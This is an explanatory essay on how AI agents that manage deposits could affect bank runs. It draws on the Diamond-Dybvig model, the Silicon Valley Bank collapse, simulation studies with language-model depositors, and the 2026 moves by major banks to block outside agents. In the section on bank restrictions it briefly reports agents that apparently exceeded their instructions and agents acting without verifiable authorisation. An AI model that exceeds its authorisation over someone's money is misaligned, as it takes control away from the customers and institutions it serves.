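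An agent's default rule may matter more than which company's model it uses, especially if agents also prompt trades that clients would not otherwise make. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* reports that alerts from a robo-adviser made clients more likely to adjust their portfolios, and that those who did usually followed its recommendation. In March 2020, more than nine in ten of Vanguard's clients made no trade. An agent that sells unless its client objects would sell for clients who were just as inattentive.

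## Bank runs and agents that move deposits

Most people leave their money in the same bank for years, and banks rely on this when they lend the money out. An agent that checks an account every hour and can transfer money by itself might move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, or empty the account at the first sign that the bank is in trouble. Bankers and officials argued about both dangers in the autumn of 2026, often without distinguishing between them.

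### One bank with two outcomes

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a sound bank can fail just because its depositors expect it to. In the earlier example, a bank holds $1,000 from each of 100 depositors. It keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out the other $80,000, for which borrowers will repay $88,000 in a year. Before then, 20 of the depositors will need their money, while the other 80 can wait.

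If only those 20 withdraw, the cash covers them. The other 80 share the $88,000 and get $1,100 each, so they have a good reason to wait.

If all 100 depositors want their money today, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry. If it gets 50 cents on the dollar, it has $60,000 in total, so the first 60 people get their $1,000 and the other 40 get nothing. Everyone joins the rush, because a depositor who joins has a 60% chance of being paid, while one who waits is sure to lose everything.

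Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, and the loans are equally good in both. To raise $1,000 for one extra withdrawal, the bank sells loans that would have brought in $2,200, so it takes only 7 of the 80 patient depositors leaving to start a run. Those who wait get about $1,011 each if 6 leave, but about $995 if 7 leave. That is less than the $1,000 they could withdraw today, so they want to leave too.

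The model doesn't predict which outcome will happen. Economists use the term *sunspot* for an event that determines the outcome because everyone sees it and expects others to react, even though it has nothing to do with the bank's health. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that supervisors can't measure a sunspot or test a bank against one. But some sunspots might be easier to find when AI agents manage deposits. A supervisor could show popular AI models a false headline about a bank and count how many would withdraw.

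### Why random choice doesn't help and insurance does

Choosing at random helps drivers spread over two roads, but at the bank a depositor gains by following the crowd.

Suppose each of the 80 patient depositors' agents withdraws with the same probability. At 5%, about four withdraw and waiting pays about $1,042, so each agent would do better never to withdraw. At 10%, about eight withdraw and waiting pays about $978, so each would do better always to withdraw. The two choices are equally good at just over 8%, but that balance is unstable because a few extra withdrawals make withdrawing more attractive, which leads to more withdrawals.

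Random delays don't remove the reason to withdraw either. If all 80 agents decide to withdraw and each waits a random number of minutes, the bank still gets all 80 requests, spread over a longer time. An agent that skips its delay is also more likely to be among the 60 that get paid.

But time does help if the bank can use it to find better buyers for its loans.

| What the bank gets for a dollar of loans | Patient depositors who can leave before the others gain by following |
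|---|---|
| 50 cents | 6 |
| 70 cents | 14 |
| 90 cents | 36 |

*Deposit insurance* removes the reason to run. If the government guarantees everyone's $1,000, a patient depositor never loses by waiting, however many others leave. If all the patient depositors wait, the insurer pays nothing. But insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money, so it may take more risks. US insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and large companies often hold far more than that.

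### How private information can decide the outcome

In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that small differences in what people know can leave only one possible outcome in a speculative attack on a currency. Other economists later applied the idea to banks. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to a mutual fund, whose investors can also start a run.

Suppose 100 investors each hold a share worth $1, and 50 of them may sell it back to the fund today. The fund must give up $1.50 of assets to raise each $1. Let X be what a share will be worth later, on average, if nobody sells. If X is below $1, everyone who can sell does, and if X is above about $1.92, everyone holds, because holding pays more than $1 even if the other 49 sell. Between those values, a run may or may not happen if everybody knows X exactly.

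Now suppose each investor has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of X. An investor with a borderline estimate can't tell how many of the others have a lower one, so any number of departures from 0 to 49 seems equally likely. On average, waiting then pays about 0.81 times X, which is more than $1 only if X is above about $1.23. Because the errors are small, nearly everyone leaves when X is below that value and stays when it is above.

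The result depends on the estimates being different. Agents that run on the same model and read the same data feed may all arrive at the same estimate, and each may be able to work out that the others have too. Both a run and calm could then be possible again across the whole range from $1 to $1.92. More generally, Rajan and Ruaño note that it is hard to know how much people's estimates differ in a real run, because people learn from official statements, private messages and social media, and the run itself changes what they read.

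### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank in California served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. Its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, while the start-ups were spending their cash. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

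On 9 March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) cites this figure from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. According to the review, the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. The withdrawals made and expected over the two days came to more than four fifths of its deposits. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days.

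About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so most of the money was exposed in the same way as the uninsured deposits in the example. But the bank also had real losses on its bonds, and if it had been forced to sell them all, it would have had little or no capital left, so this was not purely a panic at a sound bank.

The depositors were also unusually closely connected, and their actions were highly correlated without any AI agents. A small number of venture capital investors advised many of the start-ups, and when some of them said to move the money, many finance chiefs heard it within hours. The Fed's review attributed the speed of the run to social media, a concentrated and well-connected clientele, and technology that allowed immediate withdrawals.

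Rajan and Ruaño cite a study of payments data that found run-like outflows at 22 US banks that month. A small number of large depositors drove these runs, and the banks tended to have weak balance sheets. The danger from agents therefore depends partly on whose deposits they manage. A household with $8,000 in an insured account had nothing to gain from running, so an assistant acting in its interest would have left the money alone. An agent managing cash for a company with $20 million in one bank would have had strong reason to move it.

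### Experiments with model depositors

Anand and colleagues put 30 AI investors into a fund like the one above. They tested language models and, separately, *Q-learning* agents, which start with no knowledge of the game and learn by trial and error which action earns the most.

The Q-learning agents learned to act together, but they ran much more often on a bond fund than on a share fund, even under the same economic conditions. They seem to have reacted strongly to the risk that a bond would pay nothing. Theory predicts that a run may or may not happen when economic conditions are middling, but when the agents knew the state of the economy, they always settled on one outcome.

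The language models reasoned about the game instead, and the type of fund did not affect their decisions. When the fund could sell its assets at fairly low cost, they rarely redeemed early unless the investments were so poor that early redemption was best for everyone. When selling was very costly, even the models that reasoned at length did not converge on one action in part of the middle range. Reasoning generally made runs less likely, but it also made withdrawals vary more from round to round.

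Fu and colleagues' experiment produced many more runs. Fifteen depositors, all running on the same model, decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. The bank paid withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. Each agent saw its own position and the bank's finances in the previous round, but couldn't talk to the others. Fu and colleagues tested seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families, five times each.

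The bank failed in 27 of these 35 runs (77%). It failed every time with four of the seven models, and it survived 8 of the 15 runs with the other three. In a similar game in which eight lenders could demand early repayment from a borrower, 83% of runs ended in default. Failure was much rarer in a crowdfunding game, where investors who hesitated didn't destroy anything and 77% of projects went ahead.

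These agents already acted at random, since each stated a probability of withdrawing and the software drew the action from it. That may have caused some of the failures, because small probabilities accumulate over rounds. An agent that gives itself a 5% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. Fu and colleagues also chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail.

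The agents could then make binding promises to stay. The most effective arrangement at the bank was a coalition that the depositors organised themselves. Members could see how much money the others had committed and had to give notice before leaving, and anyone who left couldn't return. With such coalitions, the bank failed in only 26% of runs of the game. The bank could also pay depositors to stay, but these payments added to its debts. Across all three games, about 30% of participants committed early when offered payment, compared with 60% in coalitions. The promises worked best when most participants made them before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

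The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they model different situations. In the basic model of Anand and colleagues, the fund always has enough to pay everyone who may leave, so an investor who waits still holds a stake with some value. In the game of Fu and colleagues, the bank can run out of money, and the agents watch it weaken round by round. Together, the results suggest that language models can reason that they don't need to withdraw when the facts are clear and assets are easy to sell, but do so much less reliably when a bank is visibly losing cash.

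Rajan and Ruaño used language models to imitate human depositors. The simulated customers differed in risk tolerance and trust in social media, and could post messages for other customers to read. The pattern of connections between them came from Twitter activity in March 2023. Better-connected customers ran on the bank more often and faster, even when its finances were the same. The risk of failure at other banks rose abruptly once the rate at which information spread between banks reached about 0.10.

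In a scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank, the simulation reproduced the order in which the banks ran into trouble. This is a weak test, since Rajan and Ruaño built the scenario with data from the crisis. But uninsured customers also withdrew much more than insured ones, as the theory predicts.

### Calmer markets with faster crises

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI would make financial crises faster and more severe. When a shock hits, every institution has to decide whether to stay or run, and those that run first lose least. AI can make this decision quickly, and systems trained on similar data may make the same choice. A crisis that used to take days or weeks might then take minutes or hours.

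They don't expect AI to run at every shock. If the systems conclude that a shock is harmless, they may buy when people would have panicked, which calms the market. The result could be fewer small disturbances and worse large ones. The behavior of the language models in Anand and colleagues' work is consistent with the first prediction, since the models didn't withdraw their deposits when the economy was strong. The prediction of worse large disturbances rests mainly on theory, although Silicon Valley Bank shows how large a run can become in a day even when people make the decisions.

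Faster withdrawals also give the authorities less time to respond. In 2008, officials often had until Monday morning to arrange a rescue. If agents can move money through instant payment systems on a Saturday night, officials may no longer have the weekend to arrange one.

### Looking for interest is not a run

The 2026 dispute over AI agents' access to bank accounts began with a process much slower than a bank run. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can connect to its users' financial accounts. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that such assistants might keep moving idle money to accounts that pay more interest. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that some accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%.

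Sløk called this a run, but runs are dangerous because each withdrawal makes it more urgent for others to withdraw. Moving $10,000 to an account with a better rate doesn't have that effect. It may even make the same move less attractive to others, because a bank that takes in many new deposits can lower its rate, and one that is losing them can raise its own.

The cost of waiting also differs greatly. A saver who moves $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% interest to one paying 4% gains $390 a year, or just over a dollar a day, so random delays would work well here. A company with $20 million in a bank that might fail tonight could lose millions by waiting.

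Depositors who move their money only to earn more interest can still cause a run. If a bank loses low-interest deposits faster than it expected, it may have to sell bonds at a loss, and news of the loss can frighten uninsured customers into withdrawing their money. Roughly this happened at Silicon Valley Bank, although its customers were initially withdrawing money to spend it. A bank that loses 10% of its deposits over two years can adapt by lending for shorter periods, but it would have much more trouble if it lost them in a week because a million agents noticed one competitor's new rate.

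### What the banks said about outside agents

Within one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside AI agents could not move their customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Hong (2026) adds in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that the bank blocks agents that log in with a customer's password but supports data sharing that customers have authorised through approved services.

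Citigroup likewise bars agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets customers give some services read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve any transfer out of an account. It is limiting agents while it works out who has to pay when an agent makes a mistake.

Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Schwab is blocking agents that try to log in for clients. Schwab is also testing a controlled connection for traders' AI models. *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a small trial with one model, in which Schwab controls the login and the model can't transfer funds.

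Banks have a real security concern, because a correct password doesn't show whether the customer sent the agent, what the customer asked for, or whether a criminal has taken the agent over. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that some agents had reached accounts and apparently exceeded their instructions. Meta is developing a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. If banks accepted it, they would have less reason for a complete ban.

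The number of agents seems small so far. PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week. Schwab's clients have $13.3 trillion there, so that many attempts couldn't noticeably affect its deposits. More customers might try if they expected to succeed.

### Barr's warning and the doubters

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed bank runs in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November. He warned that even legitimate agents could speed up runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). An agent might detect a better interest rate or a sign of strain and move deposits immediately, leaving banks and supervisors less time to respond.

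Barr also said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He wants safeguards including the customer's explicit consent to each specific action and technical limits on what agents can do, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

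The Fed had just published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is poor evidence about bank runs, because the contacts were also thinking of cyberattacks, borrowing to fund AI investment and a possible fall in share prices.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives two reasons to think an agent-led run is unlikely for now, technical hurdles and the inertia of depositors. The hurdles now include the banks' own restrictions. Inertia is a weaker reason in the long run, because a user has to act only once, to set up the agent. But many people may never give an agent permission to empty their account.

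Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, dismissed the worry about interest as completely exaggerated, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). He said customers have long been able to move their money online to better-paying accounts within minutes. That is true, but so much money still earns nothing because few of them bother, and we can't infer from this what would happen if an agent moved the money for them. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, judged Sløk's warning only slightly premature.

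### Stability and cheap deposits

Banks also benefit greatly when customers leave deposits idle. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to Albu. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined profits. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits to better-paying accounts.

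Low-interest deposits have some public value. Because they rarely move, a bank can use them to make long loans, such as mortgages, at lower rates. If savers always moved their deposits to the best rate, banks would have to pay more interest, and would probably lend for shorter periods or charge borrowers more. But it is odd to make inattentive savers pay for this, especially since some have little money and never learned that better accounts exist.

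The restrictions also don't match the danger of a run very well. In March 2023, frightened depositors moved money from regional banks to the largest ones, so JPMorgan is more likely to gain deposits in a run than to lose them. Most household deposits are insured, and people can empty a large company's account in a few minutes without an agent. If runs were the main concern, a bank could let agents move small insured sums and restrict only large transfers.

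Security and liability therefore explain the bans better than fear of a run does, and because banks benefit from idle money, they have little reason to lift the bans quickly. JPMorgan is building its own service, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare cash. It may pay savers more, but the bank would still make the decisions. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. In return, regulators could ask banks to set a date for admitting agents that can prove they are authorized.

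One compromise would let agents move insured savings only after a random delay of one to three days. Customers would lose very little, about $2 on average for $10,000 in savings, and when a single competitor offered a new rate, agents could no longer withdraw a million customers' money on the same afternoon.

### Which remedies would stop a run

*Insurance* works best because it removes the reason to leave. An agent could fully insure a company's $10 million under current law by spreading it over 40 banks, which would be tedious for a person. Some firms already offer this through networks of banks. But the insurer would be responsible for more money, and fewer depositors would watch for reckless banks. Agents also have to know the insurance rules, since one that mistook an insured account for an uninsured one would withdraw the money needlessly.

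*Suspension of withdrawals* fully prevents a run in the simplest version of Diamond and Dybvig's model. The bank announces that it will pay the first 20 people and then close until its loans mature. It never has to sell the loans early, so patient depositors know they will get $1,100 and have no reason to rush. But a real bank doesn't know how many customers need cash. If 30 do, ten of them can't pay for the roof or the hospital.

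The prospect of suspended withdrawals can also cause a rush, as an approaching trading halt can in a stock market. In March 2020, US money market funds could block withdrawals or charge a fee if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, and investors withdrew money faster when a fund approached that level. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped the rule in 2023.

*Notice periods* give a bank time to find buyers for its loans. If a week's notice raised the price of the example bank's loans from 50 to 90 cents on the dollar, the number of patient depositors who could safely leave would rise from 6 to 36. US banks already reserve the right to require seven days' notice on many savings accounts, though they almost never use it. But depositors lose nothing by giving notice, so an agent could give it every week as a precaution and cancel whenever the bank still looked healthy.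 Losing a week's interest for each cancelled notice would discourage that. The coalitions of Fu and colleagues also required notice, but members had joined voluntarily and could see who else was staying, so the experiment doesn't show how well notice works alone.

Transfer limits slow the largest depositors most, which is useful because they drove the runs of 2023. Suppose a bank has 40,000 business accounts with $4 million in each. A limit of $100,000 a day per account would hold withdrawals to $4 billion a day, a fortieth of the deposits. It would also stop a company from paying $2 million in wages. A limit that applied only to agents would do less harm, but a worried finance chief could avoid it by making the transfer personally.

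*Customer confirmation* of transfers protects against agents that malfunction, misread a headline or are taken over by criminals. It also spreads routine transfers over time, but it would help much less in a real panic. Silicon Valley Bank's customers made their own decisions and still asked to withdraw $40 billion in a day. Asking 100,000 people at once whether to withdraw their money from a particular bank might even start a run.

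*Central-bank lending* lets a sound bank pay everyone without selling its loans cheaply. If the central bank lends the example bank $72,000 at 5% interest, the bank can pay 92 people immediately. When its borrowers repay the $88,000, the bank repays the central bank $75,600 and has $12,400 left, more than enough for the other eight people. Depositors who understand this have no reason to rush to withdraw.

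For emergency lending to work against fast agents, the bank has to arrange the loan before the run. The Fed's review found that Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022, had little collateral ready there and couldn't move more in time. Instant payments also run at night and at weekends, so emergency loans would need to be available then too. Danielsson and Uthemann favour loans that start automatically when certain conditions are met, because officials may be too slow to approve each one. Automatic loans could be dangerous if the bank's assets were worth much less than it reported. The central bank would then be lending to a bank that was going to fail anyway, while the uninsured depositors with the fastest agents withdrew all their money.
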